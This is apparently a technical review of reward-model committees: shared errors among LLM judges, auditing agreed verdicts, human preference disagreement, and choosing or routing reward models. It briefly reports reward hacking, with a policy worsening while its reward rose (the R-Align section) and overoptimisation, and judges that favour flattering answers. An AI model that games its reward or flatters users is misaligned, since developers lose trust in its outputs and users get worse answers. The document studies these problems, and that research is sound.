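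Mixing strong and weak models raises the effective number but does not necessarily improve the verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. A majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was 93.3 per cent accurate.

Ignoring the correlation also makes evaluations look more conclusive than they are. Hossain and colleagues took repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench and tested whether the judges significantly favoured the better answers. The result was significant in 79 per cent of samples when they counted every vote as a separate observation, and in 52 per cent when they counted each pair once.

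These studies used general language models as judges. There is less evidence on models trained as reward models, but it supports the same conclusion. Afrin and Shihab's committee of four reward models, from three families, was worth about 1.5 independent models.

Models share errors in forecasting as well as in judging. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That figure overstates how much the models have in common. Forecasters who always said 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would all miss by the same amount on every question.

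Asking one model repeatedly does not replace asking independent judges. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, another older OpenAI model, on hard multiple-choice science questions. On questions where at least 80 per cent of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent across all questions.

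### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Two committees can have the same effective number of votes but very different numbers of errors that all their models share. In an invented example, three models judge 1,000 preference pairs. Each model gets 200 wrong, and any two are both wrong on 80.

| | Committee A | Committee B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 560 | 640 |
| Exactly one wrong | 360 | 120 |
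| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 240 |
| All three wrong | 80 | 0 |

The correlation between any two models' errors is 0.25 in both committees, so each committee is worth two independent votes. Each is unanimous on 640 pairs and split on 360. Committee A is wrong on one in eight of its unanimous pairs, while committee B is right on all of them. A does better under majority voting, with 80 errors to B's 240, but a developer who planned to have people check every split pair would much prefer B.

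Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them are wrong at once. Chen also gave 67 models 330 competition maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, about 2.5 times the rate a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Because there were only 17 such problems, that ratio is uncertain (90 per cent interval 1.7 to 3.4).

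The format of the questions also affected how many errors the models shared. When Chen asked 79 science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 10. With options, at least one model got each question right, probably because some model will usually guess correctly. A preference pair has only two options, so lucky guesses should be common in a large committee. A lucky guess turns a shared error into a disagreement, which helps only if someone then checks the pair.

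### When two models accept the same false claim

With two models, the correlation and the two error rates do determine the rate of shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied models that judge whether claims are true. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

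Suppose one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent. If their errors are uncorrelated, 0.5 per cent of false claims are accepted by both. A correlation of 0.3 raises this share to 2.5 per cent, so disagreement exposes only half of the better model's mistakes. The share is highest, at 5 per cent, when the weaker model repeats every mistake the better one makes.

People often advise pairing models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a verdict from a model's internal activations. Errors had an average correlation of 0.26 in pairs from different families and 0.36 in pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent when the models came from different families, and with another type of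 probe it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs.

Kohli's results also suggest that model family is a poor predictor of shared errors. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between others, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. Eisenstein and colleagues found that different pretraining made reward models less alike, so variety is still worth having. But a developer should measure how many errors a particular committee shares rather than infer it from the models' names.

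Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of contradictory claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose that in 100 such pairs both models accept the false claim 10 times, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. The contradictions show that the shared error rate is at least 6 per cent. In the other 4 cases, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones.

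On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone could prove an error rate of only 2 to 11 per cent.

A developer can test whether a judge that reads two answers together favors whichever comes first by swapping their order. This test would find nothing in a reward model that scores each answer separately, because order doesn't affect its scores, but the model can still be wrong about which answer is better.

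Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out false claims among those that both models accept. On data like its training data, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On new datasets this fell to between 64 and 66 per cent, and for some pairs of models the detector did worse than guessing.

A simpler method, which needed no extra labels, was to start with the claims where the less confident of the two probes was closest to undecided. In the top tenth of that ranking, 23 per cent of claims were false, compared with 10 per cent overall. The equivalent for a committee of reward models would be to start with pairs on which the models agree but by small margins, though this would miss errors that every model makes confidently.

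### Checking agreed pairs at random

If people check only the pairs that the models disagree on, the developer can't learn how often the models are wrong when they agree. Some human checks should therefore go to randomly chosen pairs that the models agree on.

A developer who checks 59 randomly chosen agreed pairs and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident that the shared-error rate is below 5 per cent. If a share p of agreed verdicts are wrong, the chance that m random checks find no error is (1 − p)ᵐ, which for p = 5 per cent first drops below 5 per cent at m = 59. The developer needs 93 checks to reach the same conclusion if one error turns up, and 124 if two do. The developer should fix the number of checks in advance, because adding checks until the result looks good makes the true confidence lower than stated.

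Among Kohli's unanimous verdicts, of which 9.1 per cent were wrong, 59 checks would find about five errors on average and would have a less than 1 per cent chance of finding none. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the pool, so 59 are enough for ten thousand agreed pairs or ten million. Stricter limits require more checks without an error, 299 for a limit of 1 per cent and about 3,000 for 0.1 per cent.

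A good committee can still fail the test. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, the committee has only a 30 per cent chance of passing a test that allows no errors in 59 checks. It has a 55 per cent chance of passing one that allows up to two errors in 124 checks, so a developer who expects a few errors should plan for the larger sample.

A low overall error rate can hide a serious problem with one kind of prompt. If prompts that invite flattery make up 2 per cent of the pairs on which the models agree, a sample of 59 pairs will include about one of them, so it may reveal no errors even if the models get half of such pairs wrong. The developer needs a separate sample for each kind of prompt that matters, and new samples as the policy changes.

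The result also depends on who checks the verdicts. A person who errs on 10 per cent of pairs will reject about six of 59 correct verdicts, so a committee that made no errors would appear to have a shared-error rate of 10 per cent. A second person can review the rejected verdicts and restore most of them. That won't help if the first person favours confident or flattering answers as the models do, because they will approve the wrong verdicts and the second person won't see them. Using an answer key or a test avoids this, but much of what reward models score has neither, and people often disagree about which answer is better.

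## When models disagree because people do

Reward models can also disagree because the people who labelled their training data wanted different things. If one person likes short answers and another likes thorough ones, separate models trained on each person's labels will rank a short answer and a thorough one differently, and each model may correctly predict what its own labeller prefers.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such splits are in two datasets that record each person's label separately. MultiPref has four labels for each of about 10,000 preference pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. Not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, people picked different answers on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the split pairs to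 find out why people disagreed, and found several causes for some pairs.

| Some causes of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. More careful labelling would not settle disagreement over this pair. It might settle some disagreements over errors, since one labeller can notice an error that another misses.

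Models trained on feedback from different people inherit those people's differences. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) trained models on 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in different social groups. It found that the models' behaviour depended on both which group gave the feedback and the technical choices in training. A developer can create similar differences by training one reward model to score brevity and another to score completeness.

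### A pair that splits 60 to 40

Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw, and the policy writes a blunt answer and a gentle one. Of the people who might label this pair, 60 per cent prefer the blunt answer and 40 per cent the gentle one. With 100 labels, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who prefer the blunt answer runs from about 50 to 70 per cent. With 10,000 labels, it runs from about 59 to 61 per cent. More labels make the estimate of this share more precise, but they don't reduce the disagreement among the people labelling.

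Whether a committee splits on this pair depends on how the developer trained its models. If every model is trained on everyone's labels, the best-fitting margin is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for all of them. They all score the blunt answer higher, and nothing marks the pair as one where two in five people prefer the other answer.

Now suppose the developer trains five reward models, each on a different person's labels. Three of the people like blunt answers and two don't, and each model gives a 95 per cent chance to the answer its own person would prefer. The vote is three to two for the blunt answer, and the average predicted chance that it is preferred is 59 per cent. The total entropy is 0.98 bits, of which mutual information makes up 0.69, so the usual formula would class most of the uncertainty as model uncertainty, the kind that more labels should reduce. But the formula assumes that all the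 models are estimating the same preference. These models are estimating different people's preferences, so more labels from the same people would only make each model more confident in its existing prediction.

Zhang and colleagues found that a small margin between a reward model's scores for two answers did not predict that people would disagree about which was better. They tested models that give each answer a single score, including two large public ones. When they compared a pair of answers that split people with a pair on which people agreed, the split pair had the smaller margin 40% to 49% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label did not help. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled preferences cannot distinguish agreement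 from an even split, and these results support that.

### Giving each answer an average and a spread

One remedy is to give each answer two numbers, an average score r and a spread s that is large when people differ about it. If opinions follow a bell curve, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A 60 per cent preference needs the fraction to be 0.25. The averages could differ by 0.36 with both spreads at 1, or by 3.6 with both spreads at 10. Multiplying all the averages and spreads for a prompt by the same positive number changes no prediction, just as adding a constant to the scores doesn't. Ordinary pairwise labels therefore can't show whether people differ more about this answer than about an answer to some other prompt.

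Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this by adding two labels for each answer, which record whether its quality clears a low bar τ₁ and a high bar τ₂. These bars are the anchors. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that the answer clears them, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values for which Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

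Suppose the low bar is "acceptable", at −1, and the high bar is "good", at 1.

| Answer | Acceptable or better | Good | Average r | Spread s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 78% | 41% | 0.54 | 2.0 |
| Gentle | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, the blunt answer still has about a 60 per cent chance of being preferred, but it has more enthusiasts and more people find it unacceptable. A cautious developer could compare the answers at the 25th percentile, which reflects the less satisfied readers. The blunt answer scores −0.81 there and the gentle one −0.67, so the developer would choose the gentle one.

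Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, its successor HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, each with 8,000 to 40,000 pairs. The anchor labels came from a Skywork reward model or from one of two DeepSeek models acting as judges. The baselines were a single-score model trained on the share of votes for each answer, the same model trained on majority labels, and a model with averages and spreads but no anchors. The table gives the accuracy of 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on two of the datasets and tested on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P.

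| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Single score, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Average and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 56.3% | 82.7% | 63.0% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

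Anchors helped a lot on RewardBench but only a little on PPE-P, where the plain single-score model did best after training on MultiPref. In reinforcement learning, the model trained on majority labels and the one without anchors soon led to overoptimisation, while the anchored models did not. The anchored models also did better in best-of-n, especially when they ranked answers by a low percentile.

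It's less clear that the method captures human disagreement. No person supplied an anchor label in these experiments. Each answer got one label from one scorer, which gives no information about how much people differ. Some of the gain may come from learning from a strong scorer. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, and the researchers dropped every pair with a tied vote. They also measured policy quality with a single gold reward model, which cannot show whether people in the minority were better served. The anchored model recovered the true spreads in a simulation where the researchers knew them, so anchor ratings from people would be a natural next test.

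Zhang and colleagues instead got a scale from people, using labels that distinguish slight from significant preferences. Their model of averages and spreads scored 0.62 at spotting pairs that people disagreed on in MultiPref and 0.58 in HelpSteer2. Both scores are better than guessing, but not good enough to replace asking people.

### Treating dissent as unreliability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep one score for everyone and let people differ in how reliably they follow it:

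P(person x prefers A to B) = sigmoid(σ(x) × (r(A) − r(B))).

Liu and colleagues call σ(x) the person's rationality and estimate it from characteristics such as age, education and religion. If the blunt answer scores 1 point higher than the gentle one, someone with a σ of 2 picks it 88 per cent of the time, and someone with a σ of 0 picks at random. A person who consistently picks the gentle answer needs a negative σ, which Liu and colleagues describe as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. The model would predict that this person prefers the lower-scoring answer on every other pair too, including questions of fact.

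They fitted the model to 42,306 pairs from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The estimated rationality was higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, and lower for people who were unsure whether they had used a language model directly. Some groups may label more carefully, but their tastes may also be closer to the fitted score, and a model with only one score cannot represent differences in taste.

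The method also gives a confidence interval for each score. Liu and colleagues used these intervals in a cautious form of best-of-n, which picks the answer whose interval has the highest lower bound. It beat ordinary best-of-n in 17 of 20 comparisons, as measured by a gold reward model, with gains of 0.7 to 2.2 per cent in the simplest setting. The interval reflects uncertainty about the shared score, so this caution does not help people whose preferences differ from that score.

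### Choosing whom to ask

A shared score makes more sense when people want the same thing but some know more than others. The developer can then choose whom to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that the most reliable person is not always the best one to ask. Someone who always picks the better answer shows which one is better but not by how much. If someone instead picks it 73 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 95 per cent of the time when they differ by 3, the frequency of their mistakes gives some information about the size of the difference.

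Before each question, their method calculates which teacher's answer would, on average, make the estimated reward most accurate, and selects that teacher. In simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 teachers, it learned faster than always asking the most reliable one. It started with reliable teachers to settle which option was better, then moved to less reliable ones to learn how much better it was.

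Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, add a price for each teacher and let the system choose to ask nobody. Their planner looks several steps ahead and weighs the price of a question against the benefit of a better reward estimate. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that jointly choose the labeller and the pair to label.

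Barnett and colleagues assume that they know each teacher's reliability, while Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it. Both assume that all teachers share preferences. Freedman and colleagues leave conflicts of values to social choice theory, which studies how groups should make joint decisions. For the blunt and gentle answers, the label depends largely on which teacher is chosen.

### Asking several people about the same pair

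A developer can find out why models disagree about a pair of responses by asking several people to judge the pair independently. If the people agree, the models lacked the right data, and the new labels will help. If they disagree, the developer has to decide whose preference should count.

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain why one label per case is not enough. Suppose a model gives each of many X-rays a 50 per cent chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels are "yes" in both cases. If two doctors label each scan, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025)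 likewise concludes that, without assumptions about the data, a model trained on single labels can estimate only its total uncertainty.

Two labels per pair are enough to measure a batch of contested pairs with similar predictions. Let m be the share of labels for the first answer and c the share of pairs on which the two people disagree. Then

total variance = m(1 − m), label noise = c/2, model uncertainty = m(1 − m) − c/2.

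If m is 0.5 and people disagree on 20 per cent of the pairs, the total variance is 0.25 and label noise is 0.10 of that, so the models could learn the remaining 60 per cent. If every pair splits like the blunt and gentle answers, m is 0.6, c is 0.48, and label noise accounts for all of the variance.

It takes several labellers to tell whether people disagree about a single pair. If people split 60–40 on a pair, two labellers will still agree 52 per cent of the time, five will all agree 9 per cent of the time, and ten will all agree less than 1 per cent of the time. The labellers should come from the groups that will use the system, because five similar people may agree on a response that others would reject.

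People may disagree because some of them missed a mistake, not because they have different values, so it helps to ask for their reasons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors and removes them before modeling the remaining disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some labels reflect no underlying preference at all. Asking the same people again a week later would expose some of these labels.

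### Whose preference should count

The simplest policy is to train on the majority label. The assistant is then always blunt about business plans, which suits 60 per cent of people. But the majority view among labellers may not be the majority view among users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people.

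Another objection is that a majority label discards answers that many people find acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts, with three people and three answers for each prompt. On 79 per cent of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. But the participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and independent random ratings at that rate would produce the same result on about 80 per cent of prompts. The study shows that a single winner hides acceptable alternatives, but the 79 per cent is weak evidence that people's backgrounds divide them.

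A developer can instead keep the whole distribution of preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward models whose votes match the split among people, so that a three-to-two vote means people are split 60–40. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for classifiers of sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language, by rewarding stated confidence that matches the share of people who chose the label. Keeping the distribution preserves information, but also careless labels, and the assistant still has to give one answer. If 60 per cent of users prefer blunt answers and the assistant is blunt at random 60 per cent of the time, it matches the user's preference in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent if it is always blunt.

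Separate reward models for different groups could do better if the assistant knows which group a user belongs to. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticises an earlier system of this kind for assuming that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) criticises the same system for ignoring variation within communities. In a Malaysian youth survey that Chua and colleagues cite, 73 per cent of Malay respondents supported continued privileges for Bumiputera, an official category that includes Malays and indigenous groups. A single model of "the Malay view" would misrepresent many of the other 27 per cent.

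Finally, the developer can set an explicit policy, such as having the assistant ask for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous, or refuse if any labeller thinks it should. People can read and dispute a written rule much more easily than a preference implicit in a reward model. But *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* warns that small groups of developers often set these norms, which can exclude other views.

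Automated evaluation can also work against the rule. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. On the 21 where the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, the judge always favoured complying. On six ambiguous prompts where a model asked for clarification, that model lost five times. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. A developer with a written policy could keep them as a separate test of whether the assistant follows the policy.

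## Choosing one reward model, for the whole job or for each prompt

The simplest response to disagreement is to pick one reward model and ignore the rest. This takes the least compute, and the chosen model's errors stay the same, so a developer who learns that it overrates bulleted lists can watch for them. Developers usually pick by accuracy on a benchmark, so the method depends on how well that accuracy predicts the quality of the answers users get.

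### How well accuracy predicts best-of-n results

The best evidence for choosing a reward model by benchmark is the strong correlation Malik and colleagues found between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results. RewardBench 2 is much like best-of-4, but many other tests of a judge are less like the task.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept, but the correlation was only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest, with ties broken at random, found the best answer for 31.6 per cent of prompts, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. This gave 21.0 per cent of the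 improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one.

The two correlations differ because most of the variance is between prompts (74 per cent in GPT-5's scores and 81 per cent in the reference scores). Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and if a judge detects this, its scores will correlate well with the reference scores even if it can't tell the four answers apart. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so it tied on two thirds of the pairs. Most reward models give finer scores and should tie less often.

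Easy test cases make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement from 21 to 67 per cent, but GPT-5 was no better than before at choosing among the other four answers. A developer should therefore test candidates on answers as similar to one another as those the policy will produce.

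A misleading score can still put the candidates in the right order, and the order is what matters for choosing one. Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
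| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranks the five in the same order as their results, while the correlation within prompts swaps the second and third. With only five judges that may be luck, but *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found something similar. It compared three ways of training reward models, and accuracy on pairs ranked them in the same order as their success at picking the best of four answers. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate at picking a verified result out of a set with four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with a single flawed one. Some drop is expected, since a judge has more chances to go wrong in a larger set. Accuracy on pairs is therefore a fair guide to which reward model to use for best-of-n, but it doesn't predict well how much best-of-n will help.

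### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

The evidence is much worse for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier findings that more accurate reward models do not necessarily train better policies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a proxy for true quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, so unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the weak correlation.

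This is partly because of how reinforcement learning works. An answer gains probability when its score is above the policy's current average, and it gains faster if the policy already writes it often. Errors therefore do little harm on answers that score below the average or that the policy rarely writes. Some errors even help. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy initially wrote the mediocre answer more often than the best one. With correct scores, it first learned to give the mediocre answer almost every time and then stalled. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy learned to give the best one directly.

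They used this to design an accuracy measure that doesn't penalize a reward model for ranking a worse answer first if that answer still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

Two judges with almost the same accuracy can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B, a general language model, with RRM-32B, a larger model trained as a judge. The two were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose.

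Both judges explain their verdicts, so Lai and colleagues checked the explanations. In their example of a bad explanation, a judge correctly prefers the kinder reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because that reply has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match the reference reasons, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. A score that required both the right verdict and a matching reason correlated with the trained policy's quality at 0.92 to 0.96, while accuracy alone correlated at 0.22 to 0.38.

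I would discount those correlations somewhat. They come from a few judges whose accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between about 73 and 76 per cent, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference reasons and checked which explanations matched them. The method doesn't work for reward models that output only a number.

Based on their own 17 reinforcement-learning runs, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the top model. A benchmark is also more useful when it resembles the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate with policy quality much more strongly than other benchmarks' scores do, in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A developer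 can reasonably use public benchmarks to rule out weak candidates, but should compare the remaining ones on their own policy's answers and, if they have the resources, in short training runs.

### Why only contested pairs separate two models

Suppose two candidates remain, A and B. When they agree on a preference pair, they are either both right or both wrong, so the pair adds the same amount to each model's accuracy. When they split, exactly one is right. If they split on a share d of all pairs, and A is right on a share q of those, then

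accuracy of A − accuracy of B = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1).

If reward models A and B disagree on 10 per cent of pairs and A is right on 60 per cent of those, A's overall accuracy is 2 percentage points higher than B's. Labels on the other 90 per cent of pairs would not change this difference.

To detect A's lead, the developer needs to show that q is not 50 per cent. The number of contested pairs required is about

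n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5))²,

where 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the lead. For q = 60 per cent this comes to about 190 labels. With randomly chosen pairs, only one label in ten would be on a contested pair, so the developer would need about 1,900. Finding the contested pairs takes no labels at all, because the developer only has to run both models.

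| Models split on | A right on | A's lead | Labels on contested pairs | Labels on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 2 points | 190 | 1,900 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 points | 190 | 650 |
| 2% | 60% | 0.4 points | 190 | 9,700 |
| 10% | 55% | 1 point | 780 | 7,800 |

The saving is greatest when the models rarely disagree, but the choice between them also matters least then. Comparing published scores is far less efficient than either method if the scores come from different test sets. Telling an accuracy of 80 per cent from one of 78 per cent would then take about 6,500 pairs for each model.

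These figures assume the labels are correct. If people mislabel a quarter of the contested pairs, A will appear to be right on 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55 per cent of them, and the developer will need about 780 labels instead of 190. Mislabelling is a realistic worry because contested pairs may well be harder than average for people too.

Reading a few hundred contested pairs also shows how the models differ. For example, B might lose mostly when the better answer is short, which a leaderboard would not show. But the labels can't show whether A is good enough, because they leave out every error that the two models share. To judge that, the developer still needs to check a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree. The result also applies only to the kind of answers in the sample, so the developer should draw new pairs as training changes the policy.

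### Choosing among many candidates

Ten candidates give 45 possible comparisons between two models, and a pair of answers that distinguishes between some of the models will not distinguish between others. Active model selection methods choose which example to label next to find the best model with few labels.

In *All models are wrong, some are useful*, Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) give each model a probability of being the best. After each label, they multiply a model's probability by 1 − ε if it was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The number ε sets how much one label counts. They next label the example that should, on average, leave the least uncertainty about which model is best.

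For example, suppose three reward models, A, B and C, each start with a probability of one third, and ε is 0.4. A and B prefer the first answer of a pair, while C and a human labeler prefer the second. The new probabilities are 0.29 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.43 for C. The most useful pair to label next would be another on which C disagrees with A and B, because that divides the probability most evenly. Labeling a pair on which all three models agree would not change the probabilities, because they would all be multiplied by the same number.

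Okanovic and colleagues found that the method worked better with ε set higher than the best model's error rate. If ε is 0.1, each label changes the odds between a right model and a wrong one by a factor of 9, so a few unlucky labels can rule out the best candidate. Larger values change the odds more slowly. They tested the method on more than 1,500 classifiers in 18 collections. It needed up to 94 per cent fewer labels than the best rival method to find the top model, and up to 72 per cent fewer to find one within a point of it. It uses only each model's verdicts, so the arbitrary constants and scales of reward models' scores would not affect it.

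*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method that needs even fewer labels. CODA tracks how often each model confuses one category with another, starting with estimates based on how well each model agrees with the consensus. On 26 image and text tasks, it found a model within a point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in more than half of cases, and with fewer than 100 labels in more than 80 per cent.

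That is consistent with the figure of 190, because the candidates in a large pool often differ by much more than 2 points, and several may be within a point of the best. Kay and colleagues also knew all the true labels, so they could see when the method had settled on a good model, which a developer with 25 labels would not know.

Both methods were designed for classifiers, and CODA would lose some of its advantage on preference pairs because the order of the two answers is arbitrary. The categories "first is better" and "second is better" therefore do little to distinguish the kinds of mistakes a model makes. Starting from the consensus is also risky when models share errors, since a reward model that is right when the others are wrong starts with a low estimate of its accuracy. Human labels can correct this only once they outweigh the starting estimate.

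### How LASeR chooses a model for each batch

A router can send different prompts to different reward models. In the tests by Malik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on mathematics and the Databricks model scored higher on keeping to the topic, so each could judge the prompts it handles better. Routing can't correct errors the models share, because when both prefer the same response, choosing between them doesn't change the verdict.

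Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, treat the choice as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, which people call one-armed bandits. A gambler with several machines has to divide their money between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. In LASeR the machines are reward models, and each batch of 16 prompts is one play:

1. The policy turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists, c, describes the batch.
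2. For each reward model k, the bandit calculates a predicted payment plus a bonus for uncertainty, c·θₖ + α√(cᵀAₖ⁻¹c), and chooses the model with the highest total.
3. The policy writes 30 answers to each prompt, the chosen reward model scores them, and the scores give ten preference pairs per prompt.
4. The policy trains on those pairs.
5. The bandit receives a payment, which is higher when the policy's training loss is lower, and updates θₖ and Aₖ for the chosen model.

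The vector θₖ stores what the bandit has learned about when using model k gives the bandit a high reward. The matrix Aₖ records the batches on which the bandit has tried model k, and the bonus is large for batches unlike those. The bonus reflects the same kind of uncertainty that a Bayesian last layer gives for a score. The number α sets how much the bandit explores.

Nguyen and colleagues train the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reinforcement-learning step. For reasoning tasks, they also reward the policy for raising the preferred answer's absolute probability.

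They used four 7-billion-parameter models as reward models and trained Llama-3-8B on three reasoning datasets. The table shows the trained policy's accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 80.23 | 68.91 | 65.74 | 71.6 |
| Eurus | 81.15 | 71.13 | 66.26 | 72.8 |
| Zephyr | 84.29 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 74.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 84.79 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 75.1 |
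| One at random for each batch | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.7 |
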